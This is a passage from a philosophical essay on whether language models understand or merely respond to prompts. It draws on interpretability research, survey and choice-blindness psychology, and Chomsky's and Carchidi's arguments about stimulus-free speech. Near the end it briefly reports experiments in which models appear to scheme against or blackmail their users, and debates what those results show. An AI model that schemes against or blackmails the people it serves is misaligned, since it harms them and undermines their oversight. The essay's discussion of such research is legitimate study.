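These examples show that such mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. They found signs that the model planned its rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or their substitute model may have had no feature for the planned word.

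### Intermediate results that never appear in the text

A later Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026), looks for steps of this kind without a substitute model. It introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, the method finds the direction in a model's internal vectors that makes that token more likely to appear, either immediately or later in the text, on average over a thousand prompts. The researchers can then read from an internal vector a short list of words that the model is in a position to use. They studied mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

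In one test, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. The model output only the copied sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers, "nine" in later ones, "seven" in later ones still, and the next piece of "crookedly" in the last layers. Nine and seven are the correct intermediate and final results, and neither appears in the prompt or in the copied sentence.

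Finding a number inside a model does not prove that the model uses it, so the researchers also altered the representations they found. When they asked the model to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they swapped the vector for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's representation of each concept into the part the lens could read and the rest. The readable part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the representation's variance. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the rest did so in only 5 per cent.

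Gurnee and colleagues compare the readable part to the global workspace, which in one theory of the human brain is a small stock of information that many separate processes share and that a person can report and reason with. When they suppressed this part, the model still wrote fluently and made many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Much fluent text therefore does not depend on this kind of reasoning, which supports the sceptics. The researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences. Their method identifies only concepts that a single token can name, and they expect it to capture the model's workspace only approximately. Readings for openly available models are on the public website Neuronpedia, so people outside Anthropic can examine this kind of evidence.

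### Narrow rules and false explanations

Arithmetic is better evidence for the sceptic. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel routes. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other uses only the last digits and a stored rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. Lindsey and colleagues call features that store such rules "lookup table" features.

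In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined how several openly available models do arithmetic and called the method a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons responded to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range, and their combined responses produced the answer. The models had neither memorised each sum nor learnt the general method that schools teach.

A table of last digits has only a hundred entries, and most adults know it by heart, but the model can use it in many contexts. Lindsey and colleagues found the rule for 6 and 9 at work in a list of astronomical measurements, where an observation that began at minute 6 would last about 39 minutes, and in a column of costs that rose by the same amount each month. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36,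 or 1995. When the researchers replaced the rule with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The rule is narrow, but the model detected from very different texts that it needed to add and which numbers to use, and how it does that remains unknown.

The model gave a wrong account of how it got 95. It said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but when Lindsey and colleagues traced the prompt containing this exchange, they found the same two routes as before. They suggest that the model learns to add in one way and learns to explain addition in another, by imitating explanations in its training text. So the explanation, unlike the sum, may be close to what the sceptic describes, a standard answer that fits the question but has little to do with how the model did the addition.

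The study by Gurnee and colleagues suggests how a model can use information without being able to report it. When they asked the model for the next word of a passage in the past tense, it produced one in the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When they instead asked for the time of the events, "past" did appear while the model was reading the same passage. If the rules for addition also lie outside what the lens can read, the model would not be able to report them when asked about its method, though the researchers did not test this.

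People can add correctly without knowing how their brains do it, so a wrong explanation of one's own method does not show ignorance of the subject. A model that explains a concept correctly but can't apply it is more troubling. In 2025, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues named this failure "Potemkin understanding", after the sham villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They asked models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to recognise, produce or edit examples of them. The definitions were nearly always right, but the models often failed at the other tasks. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and when asked, it recognised that the word did not rhyme.

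Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an examiner can judge a student by a few questions because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of familiar ways, and the questions are designed to catch these. If models misunderstand in ways that no person would, good answers to the same questions are much weaker evidence of understanding. A pupil who has memorized one sum presents the same problem on a smaller scale. A model can easily store a definition of ABAB rhyme, which appears in many textbooks and websites, but it has to use the definition to fill a gap in a new poem.

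The models in that study predate mid-2025, so its failure rates may not apply to newer ones. The failures are consistent with the evidence from inside models. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, chose rhymes in advance for some poems and showed no sign of doing so for others. A system that computes some answers, recalls others and has many separate rules for similar tasks would probably do well on one question and fail on a similar one. "Stored" and "computed" describe individual answers, and a model can give both kinds in one reply.

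### Problems that nobody had solved

A model can't retrieve the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, so unsolved problems in mathematics are a good test of the claim that models only retrieve, provided that they really are unsolved, which can be hard to establish. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that the model had found existing papers with the solutions. He had marked the problems as open because he did not know of those papers.

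One stronger case came in January 2026, when two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Harmonic's Aristotle, produced a proof of problem 728 on Bloom's list in a form that a computer could check line by line. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that they had solved it more or less autonomously, after some feedback on an earlier attempt. He and others found no earlier paper with the result, though they did find similar results proved by similar methods.

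A new proof of this kind refutes the claim that models can only repeat stored answers, but not the weaker claim that they combine stored methods. The similar results that Tao mentions fit the weaker claim well. But mathematicians also solve most problems by adapting known methods, and choosing a suitable method and making it work in a new case is a large part of what teachers mean by understanding the subject.

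How the proof was found also matters. A system that generates thousands of attempts and submits each one to an automatic checker may succeed even if most of its attempts are worthless. People would then credit the model's judgement with some of what the checker did. Solved problems also attract more attention than failed attempts. To estimate a model's reliability, one would need to know how many problems people had tried with it and how many attempts each took.

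## The claim that human thought is prompted too

The claim that input also determines human thought can mean two things. The physical version is that the state of a person's brain and everything that reaches it at one moment together determine its state at the next. The psychological version is that an immediate cue, such as a question, a picture or another person's remark, prompts most of what people think and say.

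The physical version fits on one line:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, iₜ)

Here s is the state of the brain, i is its input, and f stands for the laws of physics. The formula fits a man who repeats every sentence he hears, but it also fits a man who hums the same tune whatever anyone says to him, as well as rivers and thermostats. If physics is deterministic, the physical version is true of everything, so it applies to human thought without further assumptions, and no psychological experiment could count against it. But it leaves open whether human thinking resembles what a language model does with a prompt.

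The psychological version is an empirical claim that can be true to varying degrees. Researchers can test it by putting the same question to similar people in different words, or by asking the same people again later, and seeing how much the answers change. It is weaker than B. F. Skinner's view that surroundings control what a speaker says, and it is hardest to apply to thoughts people have when nobody is asking them anything.

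### Answers that change with the wording

In the best-known experiment, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), 152 students chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The first programme was chosen by 72 per cent of the students. Another 155 students read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of them chose the first.

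The programmes are the same in both versions. Each student read only one version, so no one contradicted himself, but if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently under the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university teachers and physicians. They argued that people tend to avoid risks when thinking about gains and take them when thinking about losses, and that the wording determines which they think about. The psychologist David Mandel has objected that many readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. If so, the two versions mean different things to those readers, who can reasonably answer them differently.

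Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments shows that such an effect can disappear when people can easily see the reason to choose differently. They asked 150 people to make two choices together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Of the 150, 73 per cent chose the sure gain with the risky loss, and only 3 per cent chose the risky gain with the sure loss. But the popular combination amounts to a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760, while the unpopular one amounts to a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is better in both cases. When Tversky and Kahneman offered another 86 people the two combinations with these sums already done, all 86 chose the better one.

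An earlier question can influence people's answers as much as the wording can. In a Cold War experiment, pollsters asked Americans whether the United States should let in communist reporters, and 37 per cent said yes. They first asked other respondents whether Russia should let in American reporters, which most favoured. In this second group, 73 per cent then agreed to let in communist reporters, presumably because the first question had made them think of equal treatment.

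*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) uses this result to argue that, on most issues, most people hold conflicting considerations (reasons for favouring one side or the other) rather than a ready-made opinion for a pollster to record. A question brings some of these considerations to mind, partly by chance, though those the person has thought about recently are more likely to come up. The person then answers by averaging whatever came to mind.

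The theory has much in common with sampling from a language model. Suppose a woman has ten considerations about a policy, six in favour and four against, and answers on the basis of the first one that comes to mind. If each is equally likely to come first, she says yes with a probability of 0.6. The probability that she gives the same answer in two separate interviews is

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

With nine considerations in favour and one against, it would be 0.82. She can therefore answer inconsistently without having changed her mind. The considerations she has stored set the odds of each answer, and chance and recent events determine which one she gives.

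Real respondents are about as inconsistent as the woman with six reasons against four. In a 1980 American survey, interviewers asked people the same questions twice, six months apart. Only 45 to 55 per cent gave the same answer both times, compared with about 30 per cent expected by chance. Much of the change was to or from the middle of the scale or "unsure". On policy towards Russia, 42 per cent of respondents took the same side both times, and 13 per cent switched between wanting cooperation and wanting a tougher line.

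Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 survey, with 457 interviews in May and 360 in June, to find out what people had in mind as they answered. One respondent, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. Half of the respondents had to say what they were thinking immediately after they answered, and the other half before. Of those who did so before answering, about three quarters expressed some conflict or ambivalence on each issue.

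The thoughts people reported after answering matched their answers closely, with an average correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match. For thoughts they reported beforehand, the figure was about 0.40. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of this gap to errors in recording the answers, and they warn that neither figure proves that the thoughts produced the answers. The first figure may also be higher because people who have just given an answer come up with reasons to suit it.

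### Defending a choice that one did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) used a card trick to show that people do this. Each of the 120 participants saw fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the one the participant had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

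The participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13 per cent, at the time. Adding the swaps they claimed in later interviews to have noticed raises the figure to at most 26 per cent. Some participants had two seconds to choose, some had five, and others had as long as they liked. Even with unlimited time and faces that looked quite different, participants noticed no more than 27 per cent of the swaps at the time.

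Most then explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features found only in the wrong picture, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman said that he liked her dark hair. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the ones participants gave for their real choices. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that later interviews had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the trick but were too polite to mention it. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) reports similar results with shoppers who had tasted jam or smelled tea. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when cinnamon-apple jam was swapped for bitter grapefruit.

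A programmer can play the same trick on a chatbot by inventing an earlier reply for it, which it will often defend. Unlike a chatbot, a person also has a memory of the real choice, and this sometimes affected what participants said. Some praised the smile of the woman they had chosen while holding a picture of a solemn one.

Johansson and colleagues say that the experiment does not reveal the mechanism, and they do not doubt that people can form specific and detailed intentions. Participants also had little reason to care about their choices, which were between photographs of strangers and had no consequences. Someone who had spent a year deciding which house to buy would presumably notice if the seller handed over the keys to a different one. The experiment is strong evidence against the narrower belief that people explain their choices by looking inward and reading off the reasons. If they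 did, the man who chose the blonde woman would not have given dark hair as a reason.

### The same questions every ninety seconds

Nobody can rerun a healthy person the way a programmer reruns a prompt, because the person will remember the first run. Transient global amnesia, which begins suddenly and lasts six to eight hours on average, comes closest to removing this obstacle. According to the *Guideline “Transient Global Amnesia (TGA)” of the German Society of Neurology*, patients retain new information for only 30 to 180 seconds during an attack. They remain awake, know who they are, and can still cook or drive a car, but they repeatedly ask what time it is and what has happened to them.

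The Radiolab radio programme *Loops* (2011) includes recordings of a Californian patient, Mary Sue Campbell, talking to her daughter in hospital. About every 90 seconds, Campbell asked for the date, learnt that it was 24 August, realised that her birthday had passed and said "Darn". She asked what had happened, and when her daughter told her about the paramedics, she said it was creepy. Then she asked for the date again. Her doctor, Jonathan Vlahos, had seen about six such patients and thought they all repeated themselves down to the phrasing. He compared it to giving a machine "the exact same set of inputs" and seeing whether the output ever varies.

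Campbell's wording did vary a little. She asked "My birthday's already passed?" on one round and "Is it after my birthday?" on another. The input varied too. When her daughter told her they had been having the same conversation for two and a half hours, Campbell asked about that before going back to the day of the week. A video of one patient and a doctor's recollection of a few others are also not a controlled experiment, and the repetition might be partly a symptom of the illness. Still, such repetition occurs in almost all attacks. It suggests that healthy people vary their questions largely because they remember asking them, and less because their brains choose words at random.

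Campbell also understood what she heard. To be disappointed, she had to compare 24 August with the date of her birthday and conclude that she had missed it. She drew this conclusion from the same information on every round, and it was still an inference the tenth time. She is a real counterpart to the woman who answers 391 whenever somebody asks her what 17 times 23 is.

### A mind without hidden depths

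The British behavioural scientist Nick Chater makes the strongest general case for the psychological version in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He argues that the brain makes sense of one thing at a time and improvises each thought when the occasion requires it. In his account, people have no store of beliefs, motives and desires below the surface to consult when someone asks them a question. Most people assume they have one, he argues, because the brain improvises so quickly that they mistake the result for something that was already there.

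Chater compares beliefs and motives to what people see when they read. Experiments that track readers' eyes show that they take in only a few letters around the point where they are looking. The whole page seems clear to them because each part becomes clear as soon as they look at it. Chater thinks that beliefs and motives seem to be waiting inside for the same reason, since an answer appears whenever a person asks himself a question. Another of his examples is Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train in Tolstoy's novel. Because she is fictional, there are no facts about her motives beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater argues that if a real Anna had survived, her own explanation would also have been an interpretation, made up when somebody asked for it.

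Chater worked with the researchers who discovered choice blindness on *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), which examines whether a swapped choice carries over to later choices and ratings. Its subtitle, a joke that readers will enjoy the paper more if they think they picked it themselves, suggests that a swapped choice does carry over. An improvised reason can apparently become part of what a person draws on next time.

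In Chater's view, the brain builds each new thought by adapting earlier ones, much as a judge decides a case by looking at precedents. This view makes his title, *The Mind Is Flat*, especially open to criticism. If thirty years of precedents make one man answer a question about immigration with fear and another with sympathy, it is hard to see why those precedents do not count as a hidden depth. They are not finished beliefs that can simply be read out, but neither are a language model's weights, and nobody would call a model flat just because everything it writes is new. A second criticism is that the evidence comes from experiments with strangers' faces, jams and imaginary epidemics. Most people have no settled view on these subjects, so they are most likely to improvise about them.

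Similar ideas have become part of the debate about AI. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) argues that people deny understanding to models because they have a mistaken picture of themselves. In this picture, which he calls "folk-Cartesianism", the mind is a cinema where a small observer watches thoughts go by, and all mental abilities come in one package that only such an observer can hold together. Masley argues that human thinking and understanding mostly do not depend on consciousness. Where they do, he thinks they depend only on the kind that makes information available to many parts of the mind at once, and that current models can replicate this kind. He does not claim that models have experiences, or that they can do all the thinking people can.

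Choice blindness supports part of this, because people who observed their own reasons should have noticed the swap. But the argument removes only one ground for denying that models understand. If people improvise their reasons rather than observe them, a model that does the same is no worse off in that respect. Whether a model can do what people do when they understand something is a separate question, which Masley leaves to the second part of his essay.

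### Cues that fail to work

Some of the most striking evidence that cues influence people has turned out to be unreliable. In 1996, the psychologist John Bargh and colleagues reported that students who had rearranged sentences containing words about old age, such as "wrinkle" and "Florida", walked more slowly down a corridor afterwards. Psychologists call this social priming, and for years textbooks presented it as proof that people react to cues without knowing it. In 2012, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment, timing the walkers with infrared sensors, and found that the words alone had no effect. Participants slowed down only when the experimenters expected them to.

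Other famous results also failed to replicate. A 1998 study reported that people who first thought about professors scored 13 percentage points higher on a quiz than people who first thought about football hooligans. Michael O'Donnell and colleagues reported in 2018 that when 23 laboratories repeated the study with about 4,500 participants, the difference was 0.14 percentage points.

Other cues have effects that do replicate. In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues published the results of running the same 13 classic experiments on 36 groups of participants, more than 6,000 people in all. They replicated the effect of the disease problem, though it was about half as large as in 1981. They also replicated the effect of the question about foreign reporters, with North Korea in place of the communist countries. But in two social priming experiments, a picture of the American flag failed to make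 people more conservative, and a picture of money failed to make them more favourable to the existing social order.

The cues that worked were part of the question or closely related to it. A person weighing up an epidemic has to think about the lives at stake in some terms, and the question's wording supplies those terms, whereas a flag in the background of a photograph has no such role. The evidence for the psychological version is therefore much stronger for the question a person is answering than for everything else in view.

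Even the wording of a question does not always change people's answers. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) found that presenting an issue in different terms changed how many people supported each side in two of the four areas he tested. In a later essay on the book in which he developed his theory further, he acknowledges that his model overlooks some "harder-to-shape attitudes".

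Personality is even harder to shape. In 2000, Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined the results of 152 long-term studies. When researchers measured the same people's traits about seven years apart, the correlation was about 0.3 for young children, 0.6 for people of thirty and over 0.7 for people past fifty. An anxious person of fifty will probably still be more anxious than most people their age at fifty-seven, despite having met countless different cues in between. This is consistent with the survey results, because a person's answer on one occasion can depend heavily on the question even if their average over many occasions stays much the same.

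### People and models with the same instructions

Most comparisons between people and models rely on assumptions about what people would do. In 2022, Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick gave language models various instructions for judging whether one sentence followed from another. The models did about as well with misleading or irrelevant instructions as with proper ones. Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly without proper instructions, so they took this result as a reason to doubt that models use instructions as people do.

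A year later, in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave the same test items to people and to four models. They collected 597 responses online and excluded 93 participants who had answered suspiciously fast. Each participant saw only one test item before a few control questions, so that nobody could learn the task from examples.

For the misleading instructions, the researchers chose sentences that would reveal which task a participant was doing. In one example, a participant reads a passage in which a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe, and is asked whether the passage shares a lot of words with the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck". Someone who follows the instruction will say yes, while someone who ignores it and checks whether the sentence follows from the passage will say no.

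People generally followed the instruction. The models T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to ignore it and judge whether one sentence followed from the other, and GPT-3.5 did this to a lesser extent. GPT-4 behaved most like the human participants, but inconsistently. When the instruction asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, GPT-4 always judged whether one followed from the other, while people always answered the question they were given.

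Webson and colleagues got a different result with irrelevant instructions. They put an unrelated remark between the two sentences, such as a complaint about grammatical endings, and left people to guess what to do. Like the models, people mostly judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. With the complaint about grammar, people were right 79 per cent of the time and the models between 67 and 83 per cent. People therefore also showed the behaviour that had seemed to count against the models in 2022.

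In the misleading condition, the prompt controlled people's answers more than the models'. The participants who answered the question about shared words presumably followed the instruction because they understood it, whereas T0++ did not follow it. So dependence on a prompt need not mean a lack of understanding.

The study covers only one task, and Webson and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether one sentence follows from another may come more naturally than other tasks. The models are also from 2023 or earlier. Developers have since trained models much more heavily to follow instructions, so we can't infer from T0++'s failures how a 2026 model would handle the rabbit example.

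### What a cue has to work with

A French speaker who hears "Quelle heure est-il?" looks at her watch, while a man who knows no French is at a loss, because they have learnt different things. Experiments on framing can hide this effect of learning because they compare the average answers of similar groups, so any difference has to come from the wording. Tversky and Kahneman themselves thought that the way a person frames a decision depends partly on how it is presented and partly on the person's own "norms, habits, and personal characteristics".

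Zaller and Feldman's survey gives some idea of how much prior knowledge and experience contribute to people's answers. When interviewers asked what came to mind about government services, the people who knew least about politics made 2.3 remarks on average, and those who knew most made 4.7. Black respondents had more to say than white respondents about government aid to black Americans. All the respondents had heard the same few sentences, so the additional thoughts came from what they already knew and had lived through.

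A person's answer to a question thus depends on their memory, as a model's depends on its weights, but answering can also change the person's memory. A participant who has defended a photograph they didn't choose may like that face better the next time. A model's reply doesn't change its weights, so it affects later replies only while it remains in the prompt.

None of these experiments comes close to showing that a cue determines what a person will say. In the disease problem, 22 per cent of the students chose the programme with the certain outcome when told that 400 people would die, and 28 per cent gambled when they could have saved 200 for certain. Anyone who claims that cues determine human responses has to rely on the physical version of the argument and its assumptions about physics.

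The psychological evidence shows that people can understand a question and still change their answer when it is reworded. The physicians who reversed their choice between the two programmes knew what it means for 400 people to die, but they used that knowledge inconsistently. Critics therefore can't conclude that a model understands nothing from how easily rewording changes its answers. But the physicians' mistake also doesn't show that a model which makes the same one understands death, because a model could make it without that knowledge.

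## The claim that human speech is not controlled by stimuli

The comparison between people and language models assumes that input determines what people think and say. The linguist Noam Chomsky criticized a version of that assumption in 1959, and some of his followers now use his reasons to distinguish people from language models. They argue that what people say suits their situation but isn't caused by it. If they are right, Resch was wrong that brains only react to stimuli, and his comparison fails because it starts from that claim. The idea is much older than Chomsky and was first used to distinguish people from machines.

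### Descartes's language test

In the *Discourse on Method* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes imagined a machine that looked and moved exactly like a human being, and asked how anyone could tell that it was not one. This worried him because he thought that physical parts pushing on one another could explain everything in nature, including the human body, except the mind. He proposed two tests, one of which used language.

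Descartes allowed that a machine could utter words, even words that correspond to what someone does to it. It might ask what a person wanted if he touched it in one place, and cry out in pain if he touched it in another. But Descartes thought no machine could arrange words in varied ways to reply suitably to whatever people said in its presence, as even the dullest human beings can.

Géraud de Cordemoy, a follower of Descartes, extended the test in 1668. He would believe that other bodies had minds like his own if they made signs unconnected to the state they were in. He also expected their signs to follow on from his and to give him new ideas related to what he already had in mind.

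By Descartes's wording alone, chatbots have done what he thought impossible, since they give suitable and varied replies on almost any subject. The philosopher Tobias Rees suggested in 2022 that GPT-3 might already have crossed Descartes's threshold. In *Creative Minds Like Ours?* (2024), Vincent Carchidi, an independent researcher in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, reads the test as more demanding. He points out that Descartes wrote of using words to "declare" thoughts, which Carchidi takes to mean speaking of one's own volition. On this reading, the test depends both on whether the reply is suitable and on whether something outside the speaker produced it.

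Chomsky compared the Cartesian tests to litmus paper because they were meant to detect a real property, having a mind. Anyone can see litmus paper change colour, but a person who applies Carchidi's version of the test hears only words and has to judge whether anything made the speaker say them.

### Skinner, Chomsky and the painting

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner was a behaviourist, which means that he explained what people and animals do by events that an observer can see. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), he treated every remark as a response under "stimulus control", meaning that an identifiable feature of the speaker's surroundings explains it. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", for example, then on his account subtle properties of the painting control the response.

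In his 1959 review of the book, Chomsky asked how Skinner would explain the other things a person might say in front of the same painting. They might say that it clashes with the wallpaper, hangs too low or is hideous, or ask a friend about a camping trip they took last summer. Skinner could answer that a different property of the painting controlled each remark. On this account, a man who looks at a red chair and says "red" would be responding to its redness, and if he said "chair", he would be responding to whatever makes it a chair.

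A doctor who taps a patient's knee knows what the stimulus is before the leg moves, but a psychologist who follows Skinner has to hear the speaker's remark before looking for a property to match it. Chomsky objected that "we do not know what the current stimuli are until he responds". Such an explanation can be fitted to any remark afterwards, so it can't be used to predict what someone will say. Chomsky concluded that Skinner's stimuli were no longer part of the outside world, because Skinner identified them from what went on in the speaker.

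This is a strong objection to Skinner's explanations, but it does not show that speech has no causes. A lake in the corner of the painting may have reminded the speaker of the camping trip, even if no psychologist could have guessed beforehand that it would.

### Stimulus-free, unbounded and appropriate

Chomsky later named the ability he had in mind the creative aspect of language use. It has nothing to do with artistic talent, since someone who remarks that a picture hangs too low is exercising it. It combines three conditions:

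- **Stimulus-free:** the situation may prompt a remark, but no identifiable stimulus causes it.
- **Unbounded:** speakers are not limited to a fixed list of messages and can always form new ones.
- **Appropriate:** the remark suits the situation, and other people recognise that it does.

Asoulin (2013), in *The Creative Aspect of Language Use and the Implications for Linguistic Science*, uses elephants to illustrate that speech is free from control by stimuli. People can talk about elephants when nothing around them is connected with elephants, and they can talk about Federico García Lorca's poems while watching elephants in Africa. Chomsky sometimes went further and said that speech is also free from control by identifiable internal states. An animal's cry may express fear or hunger, but what people say doesn't correspond to any list of bodily states.

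Unboundedness comes from the way people combine words. A speaker can mention a hole in a tree, then the hole in the tree in the glade, then the hole in the tree in the glade by the stream, and can keep extending the phrase indefinitely. People also use many stock phrases, as Carchidi acknowledges, but they are never restricted to them.

A remark has to meet all three conditions at once. A program that strings words together at random meets the first two, but its sentences rarely suit the situation. A smoke alarm goes off at an appropriate moment, but smoke controls it and it has only one message. Ordinary speech seems to be neither fixed nor random.

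Linguists used mathematics to study part of this ability. In the 1930s, Turing and others showed precisely how a finite machine can generate an unlimited series of results. Chomsky and his colleagues drew on this work to describe a language faculty, a system in the brain that can generate unlimited sentences from a limited stock of words and rules. They set aside why a speaker chooses one sentence rather than another on a given occasion. Chomsky suspected that the human mind may never be able to answer that question.

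Chomsky's position can be understood in two ways. For Asoulin, the issue is whether a science of language can use the causes of speech, not whether they exist. Carchidi, citing the philosopher James McGilvray, reports that Chomsky uses "stimulus-free" to mean "uncaused". Only this stronger claim contradicts the parallel between humans and language models, because Resch could agree that the causes of speech are too varied for linguists to build a theory on them and still hold that every remark has causes.

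### Carchidi's case against language models

Carchidi applied the three conditions to language models in his 2024 article, again in an essay for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, *Rescuing Mind from the Machines* (2025), and most fully in a 2026 preprint, *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model produces output whenever it receives input, unless its programming says otherwise.
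2. A model produces nothing until something outside it sets its internal state in motion.
3. An observer can therefore identify the stimulus that controls a model before the model responds.
4. A model's output is appropriate only in the way that a working device is, because it serves purposes that people have given it.
5. Human speech is free of such stimuli, and it is appropriate in a sense that does not depend on serving a purpose.
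6. So language models lack the creative aspect of language use.

The preprint's title adapts a contrast that Chomsky drew from Descartes between machines, which are impelled to act, and people, whose circumstances may incline them to say something but leave them free not to. In a related complaint about Turing's test, Carchidi argues that the machine has no choice about taking part, so its behaviour depends on a stimulus from start to finish.

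To support the third premise, Carchidi says that an observer can predict an output without knowing what the prompt is about or what mood its writer is in. This is supposed to show that the observer can name the output's cause before seeing the output, which Skinner's theory did not make possible for human speech.

For the fourth, Carchidi points to the history of the models. In 2019, OpenAI described GPT-2 as far from usable for practical purposes. GPT-3 was much better, and by 2023 GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth. He attributes this progress to people shaping each new model to fit their own judgements. He says that a model either functions or malfunctions, and calls this "functional appropriateness".

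He has taken a stronger position on unboundedness over time. In 2024, he granted that models can form new strings of words, but doubted that they pair words with meanings, partly because they invent facts and give unstable judgements about grammar. In the 2025 essay, he adds that a model is confined to a ready-made list of words, phrases or sentences, while human speech is not. A model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, but it can combine them to spell any word, as a writer can with the alphabet.

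The preprint's argument depends much less on the weaknesses of current models. Carchidi accepts that they can produce new and correct mathematics, such as an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. He classes this as productivity, the power to form new structures from given elements. Creativity in Chomsky's sense requires a speaker to use that power freely, so a model could become far more productive without becoming more creative.

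### Freedom without understanding, and the reverse

Carchidi says that even if the model's internal structures allowed it to "know" or "understand" that the disproof was correct, its relation to its surroundings would be the same, and it would still be "productive, but unfree". His argument is therefore about freedom, and someone could accept all of it and still believe that language models understand what they write.

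A simultaneous interpreter shows that speech can be closely tied to stimuli and still require understanding. She speaks when the speaker does and falls silent when he stops. Anyone in the hall can identify the stimulus for each of her sentences in advance, and her sentences are good if they serve the listeners' purposes. Her work comes close to meeting Carchidi's description of a model, yet she could not do it without understanding both languages. Her freedom to take off her headphones and leave is a real difference between her and a model, but it is not what enables her to understand the speech.

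A critic who uses Carchidi's argument to deny that language models understand must therefore also assume that only a free speaker can understand. The woman with the device in her brain is a counterexample to that assumption, since she understood her sum but could not have given any other answer.

Carchidi's argument also matters less to the human parallel than it first seems. If he is right, people's speech does not depend on input the way a model's output does, and Resch's reply fails. But that would not prove the premise Resch attacked, because the case of the woman and the device counts against it without assuming anything about how people normally speak.

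### Chance and agents

Carchidi doubts that adding chance would make a model less dependent on its input. A fruit fly varies its turns at random, but he does not regard this as free will. A cockroach that feels the air move runs off along an unpredictable path, but the moving air still triggered the run. He also doubts Kevin Mitchell's suggestion that engineers might add noise to an artificial system to make its workings less determinate.

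Carchidi sets a higher standard in the preprint. A machine with some randomness would have to act independently of identifiable stimuli, but also intentionally and appropriately. Chance alone can't meet this standard, because a random remark is usually inappropriate.

The combination of chance and appropriateness is harder to dismiss. The philosopher John Collins, whom Carchidi quotes, wrote that it is as if a speaker "has harnessed randomness" in a meaningful and appropriate way. This also fairly describes sampling from a language model, since the output is often both unpredictable and appropriate. Carchidi can answer that the sampling follows fixed rules and that the output is only functionally appropriate, but then his argument depends on his distinction between two kinds of appropriateness, and the randomness hardly matters.

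Carchidi applies the same distinction to agents, which are systems in which a model takes actions, such as editing files or running programs, over many steps. He refers to a catalogue of 18 designs for such systems. In some, agents criticise their own plans or vote on what to do, and in one, an agent gathers information from its surroundings to anticipate what its user will want. He argues that in every design the agent's actions serve human goals and follow from its inputs, even if hours pass between an input and an action. He says the same of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, because people register the agents and tell them what to post about.

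But serving someone else's goals does not by itself make a system unfree. A programmer who writes software for a client also serves the client's goals, and the client judges whether her work succeeds. Carchidi could reply that the programmer took the job for her own reasons. That reply depends on where a goal comes from, and the 18 designs do not provide the support it would need.

Carchidi also discusses experiments in which models appear to scheme against their users or blackmail them, which some people might take as signs that a model has inclinations of its own. He replies that such research is possible only because a model cannot choose otherwise, so its behaviour is a product of the test. But people's behaviour also depends on how researchers set up an experiment. When Tversky and Kahneman reworded their question about the disease, far fewer students chose the certain outcome, but nobody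 concluded that the students had been unable to choose otherwise. Carchidi needs separate evidence that models lack the ability to choose.

### Predicting a reply and predicting what it says

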